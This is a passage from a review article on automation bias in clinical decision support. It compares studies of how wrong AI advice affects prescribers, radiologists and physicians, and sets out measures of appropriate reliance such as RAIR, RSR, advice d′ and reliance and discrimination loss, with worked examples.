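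In three of each student's nine cases, the software gave an alert for the unsafe medicine. In another three, it gave no alert for the unsafe medicine and a false alert for a safe one. In the other three, the students knew there was no alert system. Lyell's team randomly assigned the cases to these conditions. They told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a drug reference built into the software.

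| | No alert system | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 324 | 338 | 356 |
| Student prescribed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

If the share of wrong advice followed were the measure, silence would look more dangerous than a false alert, because students went along with wrong silence 77.8% of the time and with false alerts 64.3% of the time. The comparison with no alert system reverses the order. Students missed almost half of the unsafe medicines without alerts, so the system's silence added 28.7 percentage points. They seldom withheld a safe medicine without being prompted, so the false alerts added 56.9 points. (The paper describes these as "28.7% more" and "56.9% more" errors, but they are differences in points.)

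Raw rates of omission and commission errors are also hard to compare across studies, because they don't show how often the same people would have made each error without the system. Among the aviation studies that Goddard reviewed, one by Mosier and colleagues found omission errors 55% of the time and no commission errors, while two by Skitka and colleagues found more commission errors than omission errors.

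Many of Lyell's students did use the drug reference. In some cases the software interrupted students with another task, but only while they were looking at drug information. In the interrupted case with wrong alerts, 116 of the 120 students were looking at drug information when the task appeared, yet 69 of them withheld the safe medicine. Some may have read about a different medicine. Others may have read the right entry and deferred to the alert anyway, which would fit what Manzey's group found in its space-capsule experiments.

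Neither the interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases significantly changed the effect of wrong alerts. But the participants were students, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Experienced prescribers would probably miss fewer unsafe medicines without alerts, and might also dismiss more false alerts.

### Wrong suggestions about medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the automated suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

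That gap of 60 points combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the gain was about 40 points and the harm about 20. The suggestions influenced them either way, but estimating the harm requires an unaided reading of the same cases.

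In a later mammography experiment, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at these cancers less often and for a shorter time. One explanation Alberdi's group gave for why its readers missed cancers that the software left unmarked was that they stopped searching too early, and these results support it.

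*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the unaided comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in the same 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating, "unremarkable", in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Nine readers are too few to conclude that experience removes the effect, especially as Dratsch's most experienced radiologists still did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Moving up from "unremarkable" is also a smaller error than diagnosing an aneurysm.

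Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a real AI that had done well in the laboratory but did badly on ordinary hospital X-rays of arms and hands. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. The participants, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, each judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict and its stated confidence.

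| Group | AI right: accuracy before and after | AI wrong: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49.2% → 62.6% | 62.3% → 57.5% |
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

Right advice raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8. Final accuracy hides most of this influence. After seeing everything, participants were only five points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right, which makes the AI look almost harmless and almost useless. The gap was small because the AI's errors did not fall on the cases people found hard. In their first answers, made alone, participants were 13 points more accurate on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right. The earlier mammography examples had the opposite pattern, in which shared difficulty made the system's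 influence look larger than it was.

When the AI was wrong, students lost more than twice as much accuracy as qualified radiographers. However, Rainey and colleagues report no significant change for the examinations that the AI got wrong, and the harm estimate is based on 92 final answers. The participants also had little accuracy to lose, since their first answers to these yes-or-no questions were right only about half the time. This may be partly because 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation.

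### Flawed diagnoses from language models

Recent randomised trials have given physicians advice from large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using these models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians were offered the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

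Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, physicians lost about 28 points on each of them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors also affected only the physicians who consulted it, those physicians lost about 40 points on each flawed case. This rough figure is closer to the effect of reading a wrong recommendation than the 14-point difference is.

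However, the trial had no group without the model. Its comparison group received good advice, so the 14 points include both any harm from the errors and the benefit of good advice that the group with flawed advice missed. Suppose physicians working alone would have scored 70% on the three altered cases, good advice would have raised this to 85%, and flawed advice would have lowered it to 57%. The difference between the trial's two groups on those cases would be 28 points, but flawed advice would have lowered scores by only 13 points compared with no advice.

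A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested whether a warning could reduce this harm. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

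Both groups received flawed advice, so the trial measures how much the warning helped, not how much harm the advice did. The warning also may not have worked by making physicians more careful. The traffic light gave them a second opinion on each case, so a physician could have scored higher just by ignoring every recommendation with a red light.

### Weighing the harm against the gain

Suppose a user is right 80% of the time alone and always copies a system that is right 95% of the time. If she finds the cases the system gets wrong no harder than others, copying lowers her accuracy on them from 80% to zero, the largest drop possible from that starting point. Yet copying raises her overall accuracy by 15 points. None of the measures above would distinguish her from someone who copied a poor system out of laziness, because they all leave out how much she gained when the advice was right and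 how often it was wrong.

The net effect depends on the share of advice that is wrong, e, the gain in accuracy when advice is right, and the loss when it is wrong:

net effect = (1 − e) × gain − e × loss

The system does more good than harm as long as e stays below a break-even error rate:

break-even error rate = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Suppose another user is right 80% of the time without advice, both on cases the system gets right and on cases it gets wrong. Right advice raises her accuracy to 90%, a gain of 10 points, and wrong advice lowers it to 40%, a loss of 40. The table shows her results on 1,000 cases with two systems, assuming she responds to both in the same way.

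| System's error rate | Right decisions after right advice | Right decisions after wrong advice | Total | Change from 800 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 875 | +75 |
| 30% | 630 of 700 | 120 of 300 | 750 | −50 |

Each wrong answer does her the same harm in both rows. With the system, she makes 75 more right decisions at a 5% error rate and 50 fewer at 30%. She breaks even at an error rate of 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20%.

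By the same calculation, the gains and losses that Rainey and colleagues measured give a break-even error rate of 13.4 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8), or 74%. The AI therefore improved participants' accuracy overall even though it was wrong on 43% of the examinations, because participants were so often wrong without it. For students, who lost more when the AI erred, the break-even rate is 58%. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise with second-year medical students, also found the most benefit where students were weakest alone, although it could not reliably separate the AI's helpful and harmful influences.

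The break-even rate also depends on which errors are counted and how serious each is considered. If only the unsafe medicines in Lyell's experiment are counted, the gain is 40.8 points, the loss is 28.7 and the break-even rate is 59%. But the wrong alerts also led students to withhold safe medicines. Students made about 56 errors of either kind per 100 cases without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with wrong ones, so weighting the errors equally lowers the break-even rate to 33%. If prescribing an unsafe medicine is considered five times as bad as withholding a safe one, the rate rises to about 51%. Somebody has to choose this weighting, because the experiment measures only how often each error occurs.

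Researchers studying wrong advice have to include a lot of it. Advice was wrong 30% of the time in Goddard's and Dratsch's experiments, and 50% of the time in Lyell's cases with an alert system and in the flawed arms of the language-model trials. A system in ordinary use may be wrong much less often, so the average losses in these studies would overstate the total harm it does. The harm per error could be greater, though, because people check a system less when it is usually right.

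Some studies come closer to measuring both the errors that advice causes and the errors it prevents. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study of knee scans in which accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, while the researchers blamed automation bias for almost half of the remaining mistakes. If they were right, the AI caused fewer than two errors per 100 scans and prevented about 11. Reporting only the share of mistakes blamed on automation bias would make a helpful system sound dangerous.

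In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Some radiologists may have missed cancers because the AI rated them as low risk, but if so, the AI helped radiologists find more cancers than it led them to miss. The trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, so its result applies to the whole screening procedure, not the advice alone.

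Final accuracy can also be lower with a system's advice even when people resist wrong advice fairly well. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a radiologist gave a second reading after either an AI or another person had read the mammogram. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human), because at the chosen threshold the AI raised more false alarms than the human readers did.

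## Which measures show whether reliance is appropriate?

Two users can be equally accurate with every system a researcher gives them, even though one benefits from almost any system and the other is often better off alone. Suppose that A and B do a yes/no task with a system's advice. Both are right in 90% of cases when the system is right and in 50% when it is wrong. If s is the system's accuracy, then for both of them:

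user accuracy = 0.90 × s + 0.50 × (1 − s) = 0.50 + 0.40 × s

Each has an accuracy slope of 0.40, so plotting the results against the system's accuracy would give the same line for both.

The difference is in what they do alone. A is right 80% of the time without the system. When her answer is wrong and the advice is right, she accepts the advice half the time. When her answer is right and the advice is wrong, she keeps her answer 62.5% of the time. B is right only 50% of the time alone, but she accepts right advice after 80% of her errors and never gives up a right answer. If each is as accurate alone on the cases the system gets right as on those it gets wrong, and neither changes an answer that the system agrees with, their results are:

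A, advice right: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90

A, advice wrong: 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50

B, advice right: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.90

B, advice wrong: 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50

A is as accurate with the system as she is alone when 0.50 + 0.40 × s equals 0.80, so the system must be 75% accurate. With a 60% accurate system, she is right 74% of the time, compared with 80% alone. B is also right 74% of the time with that system, compared with 50% alone. B gains from any system that isn't always wrong.

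B is an unusual user. If she is only guessing when she works alone, she has no reason to keep her right answers more often than her wrong ones. She must learn something from the disagreement, perhaps by looking at the case again or by checking reasons given with the advice.

The table shows 1,000 cases with an 80% accurate system.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
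| Right | Right | Right | 640 | 400 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 80 | 320 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 80 | 80 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 100 |

Without the column of first answers, the two users look identical. Each has 720 right and 80 wrong final answers after right advice, and 100 right and 100 wrong after wrong advice. An unaided baseline would show that A gains 2 points from the system and B gains 32. The first answers also show that A's gain is small because she corrected 80 errors but made 60 new ones.

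### Agreement and switching

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of classifying such cases. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final answer. A wrong answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and a wrong answer after right advice as under-reliance. By this standard, both A and B over-rely on 50% of wrong advice and under-rely on 10% of right advice. But in all 100 of B's "over-reliant" cases, her answer was already wrong before she saw the advice.

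Ten other experiments counted only cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice. The remaining two classified every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, including those where the first answer matched the advice.

The most common measures give these values for A and B with the 80% system:

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | Advice, final answers | 82% | 82% |
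| Switch fraction | Switches to the system's answer ÷ initial disagreements | First answers, advice, final answers | 44% | 64% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers ÷ initial disagreements | The same, plus the correct answers | 56% | 84% |
| Relative AI reliance | Errors corrected after right advice ÷ errors that met right advice | The same, plus the correct answers | 50% | 80% |
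| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept after wrong advice ÷ right answers that met wrong advice | The same, plus the correct answers | 62.5% | 100% |

The agreement fraction is practical because a hospital could calculate it from its ordinary records without knowing which diagnoses were correct. But it can't distinguish A from B, and A's first answers already matched the advice in 680 of the 1,000 cases.

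The switch fraction leaves out that initial agreement, but it counts helpful and harmful switches together. All 320 of B's switches were corrections, while 60 of A's 140 were harmful, so B's higher fraction doesn't by itself mean that she is too easily influenced.

The switch fraction also changes with the system's accuracy, even when the user's behavior stays the same. With a 50% accurate system, A and B both switch in 40% of disagreements. With a 95% accurate system, B switches in 76% of them because a larger share of the disagreements are now her own mistakes. She still accepts right advice after 80% of her errors and never replaces a right answer with wrong advice. Studies also use different denominators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes the switch fraction as a share of all decisions, which would give 14% for A instead of 44%.

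Accuracy after an initial disagreement distinguishes corrections from harmful switches, but a user can score well on it without any ability to judge the advice. If someone who is right 80% of the time alone copies every answer from a 95% accurate system, she will be right in 83% of the cases where they initially disagreed, about the same as B.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

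In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two measures in the table, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their case-by-case definitions. A case counts towards RAIR only if the first answer was wrong and the advice right, and towards RSR only if the first answer was right and the advice wrong:

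RAIR = wrong answers changed to right ones after right advice ÷ all wrong answers that met right advice

RSR = right answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right answers that met wrong advice

For A, RAIR is 80 ÷ 160, or 0.50, and RSR is 100 ÷ 160, or 0.625. For B, RAIR is 320 ÷ 400, or 0.80, and RSR is 100 ÷ 100, or 1. RSR is one minus the rate at which wrong advice turns right answers into wrong ones. The doctors in Goddard's prescribing simulation had a RAIR of about 0.38 and an RSR of about 0.66, based on the earlier estimates.

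Unlike the switch fraction, neither measure changes with the system's accuracy if the user's response to each kind of disagreement stays the same. The two measures have to be read together, because a higher RAIR alone could mean that users judge the advice better or just that they follow more of it. A user who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a user who always ignores it has the reverse.

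Even RAIR and RSR together don't show which of two users is doing better, because the result also depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose a new interface raises A's RAIR from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers her RSR from 0.625 to 0.50. With the 80% system, she corrects 96 errors and makes 80 new ones per 1,000 cases, which lowers her net gain from 20 right answers to 16. With a 95% system, the new interface raises her net gain from 80 to 94, because the system gives wrong advice in only 40 of the cases she initially gets right.

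If A judged only 100 cases with the 95% system, her RSR would depend on about four of them. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) objects to conditional rates in general for this reason, because using only part of the data widens their margins of error. It also objects to the target of 1 on both measures. If that target is scored as met or not met, nearly every user fails, so the score can't be used to compare systems.

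RAIR and RSR also leave out every case where the user and the system are both wrong. In a yes/no task, the two must have given the same answer in these cases. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* used both measures in a task with three possible diagnoses, which were a cold, influenza and dengue. If the user diagnoses a dengue patient with a cold and the system says influenza, they disagree, but neither measure includes the case. The measures therefore wouldn't show whether a user often swapped one wrong diagnosis for another.

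### Taking advice as a detection task

A higher RAIR with a lower RSR resembles a radiologist finding more cancers while recalling more healthy women. Signal detection theory separates her ability from her threshold, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the same method to advice. In their model, right advice is the target and accepting it is a hit, while accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. Only initial disagreements count, so the hit rate equals RAIR and the false-alarm rate equals 1 − RSR:

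advice d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

bias = −½ × [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]

*Advice d′* measures how well the user distinguishes right advice from wrong advice, rather than targets from non-targets. When advice contradicts her, a user with a positive bias tends to reject it, and one with a negative bias tends to accept it.

For A, advice d′ is 0 − (−0.32), or 0.32, and her bias is 0.16. She is only slightly more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice. For B, the formula gives an infinite d′, because she never accepts wrong advice over a right answer and z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers often substitute half an error for zero errors. This would give B an advice d′ of about 3.4 if she had 100 chances to make the error, but about 2.5 if she had only ten. The estimate for a very good judge of advice therefore depends partly on how many cases she saw, even if her behaviour is the same.

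The model also gives the user's expected accuracy. If u is her accuracy alone and her errors are independent of the system's:

accuracy with advice = u × s + u × (1 − s) × RSR + (1 − u) × s × RAIR

For A and the 80% system, this is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.08, or 82%, as in the table.

The best bias depends on the user and the system. If the two are equally accurate, the best bias is zero, because when they disagree, the advice is right as often as it is wrong. A is close to this with the 80% system, and moving her bias to zero would raise her accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Because she has so little ability to tell good advice from bad, she should follow almost all advice from a 95% system and almost none from a 60% one.

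Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying bowel lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time on average. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and contradicted their first answer. They kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong and contradicted it.

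The two averages correspond to an advice d′ of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, so people judged the advice poorly and were reluctant to take it. The RSR of 0.80 does not show this on its own. Correct advice contradicted their initial answers in 21% of all cases, and wrong advice did so in 13%. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that switching answers raised accuracy by four or five percentage points, while accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have raised it by eight.

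The researchers compared this with having a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, break any tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.45 points on average, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 for people who received advice, but a bias of −0.31. On these averages, the tie-breakers did better mostly because they sided with the AI more often, not because they were better at telling when it was right.

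The model correctly predicted which arrangement would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. This result supports its accuracy formula more than its account of what people are thinking. Any two rates can be converted into a d′ and a bias, so the rates alone can't show whether people apply a threshold to the advice. Confidence ratings, or the same people's responses under different incentives, would test this.

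### Separating two kinds of loss

A score for advice-taking doesn't show how much accuracy the user is losing. Guo and colleagues' *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures this loss and divides it into two parts. It treats the final decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's recommendation. In a yes/no task, this is the switch fraction.

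The calculation compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always keeping the first answer and always following the AI.
- The benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who knows how likely each recommendation is to be right in each case and always picks the better one.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score a rational decision-maker could get while following the AI as often as the user did.
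- The last score is the one the user actually got.

The distance from the baseline to the benchmark is the most that a user could gain by judging case by case. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of it:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

*Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

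The table applies this to A and B with the 80% system. For simplicity, the rational decision-maker here knows which recommendation is right in every disagreement.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 80% |
| Benchmark | 96% | 90% |
| Constrained benchmark | 94% | 82% |
| Actual accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Reliance loss | 2 ÷ 16 = 12.5% | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Discrimination loss | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% | 0 ÷ 10 = 0% |

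A switches in 140 disagreements, close to the ideal 160, but often in the wrong ones. B never switches when she shouldn't, but she switches in only 320 of the 400 disagreements where she should. Telling B that the system is usually right when it contradicts her might help. The same message would do little for A, who needs a way to recognise the system's errors.

Measuring loss in this way also avoids overstating a large departure from the best reliance level when that departure barely worsens the result. If neither recommendation is better than a guess, every reliance level gives the same result, so the loss is zero.

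Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from an American law school admission test with AI advice, and some also saw explanations. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People followed the AI more often than the benchmark, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably have achieved little.

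In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone only 51%, according to Berger and colleagues. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even a perfect judge of the advice could hardly improve on copying the AI. An experiment like this can show whether people defer to a better system, but it can't show much about whether they can combine its advice with their own knowledge.

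The main difficulty is setting the benchmark, because in most real tasks every case is different and nobody can observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like this one. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by letting the rational decision-maker know the outcome of each case, as in the table. They calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and giving her only the average for each group. Their demonstrations mainly use the upper limit, but they report that the lower limit also supports their conclusions.

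The choice can matter a great deal for an individual user. Given A's limited ability to tell good advice from bad, she could hardly exceed 82% accuracy with this system, yet her discrimination loss measured against the upper limit is 75%. That figure includes any loss she could not have avoided, however careful she was, because the information she needed was in neither the case nor the advice.

The two losses are also hard to reduce separately, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. If B became more willing to follow the AI, she might start accepting some of its errors. Discrimination loss also combines two kinds of misjudgement, about how likely the AI is to be right and about how likely the user is to be right.

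### Measuring influence in four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues argue that researchers should measure *influence*, meaning how much the AI's output actually changes people's decisions or their confidence in them. They applied 14 measures to four studies with a reported total of 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. In each study, the clinicians gave a first answer, saw the AI's output and then gave a final one:

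- Twelve radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans.
- Twenty-one medical professionals interpreted 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs).
- Seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays.
- A group of 274 specialists and trainees assessed up to 90 short endoscopy videos of the bowel.

One measure, the *influence index*, is how much agreement with the AI increases from the first answer to the final one, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. With the 80% system, the index is 0.28 for A and 0.64 for B if each says yes and no equally often.

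| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Odds of a right answer, with AI ÷ without | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The X-ray and MRI studies show why agreement is a poor measure of reliance. Final agreement was almost the same in both, but the AI substantially influenced the orthopaedists and had no overall influence on the radiologists, who would have reached their 71% agreement without its advice.

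Self-anchoring bias compares the odds that a user keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds that the user corrects it. The MRI figure of 6.94 implies that radiologists adopted correct advice after only about one in seven or eight of their errors. They were 79% accurate alone and the AI was 80% accurate, so ignoring its advice was about as accurate as copying it, but they still missed most of the corrections it could have given them.

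The automation bias measure makes the same kind of comparison for wrong advice, and values below 1 mean that clinicians rejected wrong advice more often than they gave up a right answer because of it. Campagner and colleagues prefer this measure to RSR because it uses every case in the study, which they expect to reduce uncertainty. But cases with right advice don't show how people respond to wrong advice, so adding them to the denominators shouldn't make the estimate much more reliable. Under Campagner and colleagues' formula, the measure equals 1 when RSR is 0.5 and grows without limit as RSR approaches 0, although they state that it equals 1 when RSR is 0.

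Their measure of appropriate reliance is meant to include cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. If both were right, the case counts as appropriate when the clinician became more confident. If both were wrong, it counts when she became less confident. The measure therefore captures the AI's effect on confidence in these cases, which RAIR and RSR miss. That effect matters because a system can do harm by making someone surer of a shared mistake. But a clinician who was already certain of a right answer can't become more confident, so her case doesn't count as appropriate.

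In the X-ray study, the AI doubled the odds of a right answer, yet the score for *appropriate influence* was −0.22, which is supposed to mean that reliance was less appropriate than chance. The negative score is probably due to how chance was calculated. The calculation assumes that confidence always goes up or down, with equal probability. If many clinicians left their confidence rating unchanged, they would score below "chance" even while the AI was helping them.

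The studies also differ greatly in size. The X-ray results come from 84 decisions by seven people, while endoscopy contributed about 12,000 decisions and so largely determines the pooled results. The MRI and endoscopy studies both used simulated systems that were right 80% of the time, but the tasks and the clinicians' unaided accuracy differed too much to attribute the differences in influence to a single cause.

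### Judging the outcome or the strategy

All these measures depend on what counts as appropriate reliance, and researchers disagree about that. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two definitions that the literature often confuses. *Outcome-graded reliance* is appropriate if the user accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. *Strategy-graded reliance* is appropriate if the user follows the AI whenever it is expected to perform better than she would.

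They favour judging the user's strategy because the outcome of a single case depends partly on luck. Even the ideal user in the earlier calculations accepts some wrong advice, so she can't satisfy the definition based on outcomes.

Outcome grading can also make a user who relies too little look like one who relies too much. With a 95% accurate system, A would be right 88% of the time. She would follow 50% of its wrong advice and fail to follow only 10% of its right advice, so her over-reliance looks five times as bad as her under-reliance. Yet copying every answer would raise her accuracy by seven percentage points, even though it would also raise her over-reliance rate to 100%. Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in published studies, where teams of people and AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, but researchers attribute most of the loss to people accepting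 wrong advice.

Outcomes are still worth counting. A patient with a missed cancer is harmed whether or not the doctor's strategy was reasonable, and a hospital choosing between systems needs to know how often this happens. Outcomes are also easier to establish, because grading a strategy requires estimating how well the user and the system would each do on the case in question, and somebody has to decide which other cases are similar enough to use for that estimate.

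If the comparison covers all cases, a doctor who is less accurate than the system on average should always follow it, even when it misses a fracture she can plainly see. A narrower comparison, with other X-rays where the fracture is obvious to the doctor, would favour her own judgement. The narrowest possible comparison includes only the case itself. The better choice is then whichever answer was right, so the doctor is graded on the outcome rather than on her strategy. The upper limit in Guo's framework has this weakness.

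The dispute is therefore largely about what information a user could have had. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) includes both standards in its definition of appropriate reliance, which is relying on an AI system when it is accurate, or more precisely when it is more accurate than people, and not relying on it when it is inaccurate, or ideally whenever it is wrong. Users can meet the relative accuracy standard if they know the track records of the system and of people, but they can reject every wrong answer only if something in the case or the advice reveals the error.

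Campagner and colleagues criticise Guo's definition because it refers only to how often a rational user follows the AI, and so leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. The criticism is fair for the reliance level alone. But the rational user rejects the AI's answer whenever her own is more likely to be right, and discrimination loss includes the performance lost when a real user fails to do so.

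### How a first answer changes the behaviour it measures

RAIR, RSR, advice d′ and both kinds of loss depend on what the user would have answered without advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the researchers asked users for a first answer to find this out. Asking for it may change how people use the advice.

He and colleagues describe experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that support this. The experiments tested *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. One method was to ask people for an initial decision and let them revise it after seeing the AI's. Such methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People may also defend an answer they have given, which could partly explain why people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed so rarely adopted correct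 advice.

Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the defendant's profile, while others saw it only after giving a first answer. Accuracy and error rates did not clearly differ between the groups. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, however, they found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right overall amount of reliance without helping them recognise when the AI was wrong. The comparison of losses is less certain than the comparison of accuracy because it depends on an estimate of how people who saw the prediction immediately would have answered without it.

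Researchers can also collect unaided answers well before they give the advice. In a study by Reverberi and colleagues, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 bowel lesions without diagnostic advice and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed the same lesions with it. The delay made them less likely to remember and defend their earlier answers. But some answers would have changed on a second look even without advice.

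Researchers can also compare separate groups with and without advice, as Berger and colleagues did for studies in which people don't answer before seeing the advice. Suppose 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI about a case, but only 25% of people with advice do. The difference is 15 of a possible 40 points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 37.5%. The average of these rates over cases with right advice is the hit rate, and the average over cases with wrong advice is the false-alarm rate. The advised group can work as they normally would, but this method shows only the net change in each case. If the advice pushed some people towards the AI's answer and as many others away from it, the estimated acceptance rate would be zero.

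When groups are small, the advised group can disagree with the AI more often than the unadvised group purely by chance, which gives an impossible negative acceptance rate. Berger and colleagues set the rate to zero in such cases. This removes chance errors that make acceptance look too low but keeps those that make it look too high, so people tend to seem more receptive to advice than they are. The researchers also used zero when everyone in the unadvised group already agreed with the AI. These cases provide no evidence about acceptance, but counting them as zero lowers the average.

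How much this matters depends on how people will use the system. If a clinic's software hides its advice until the radiologist has recorded her own reading, an experiment that asks for first answers reproduces her normal work. If the software shows its marks as soon as she opens the image, the researcher could randomly assign radiologists to read with the marks visible from the start, to answer before seeing them, or to read without them. The unaided group would provide the baseline, and the difference between the other two groups would show how much asking for a first answer changed the radiologists' decisions.
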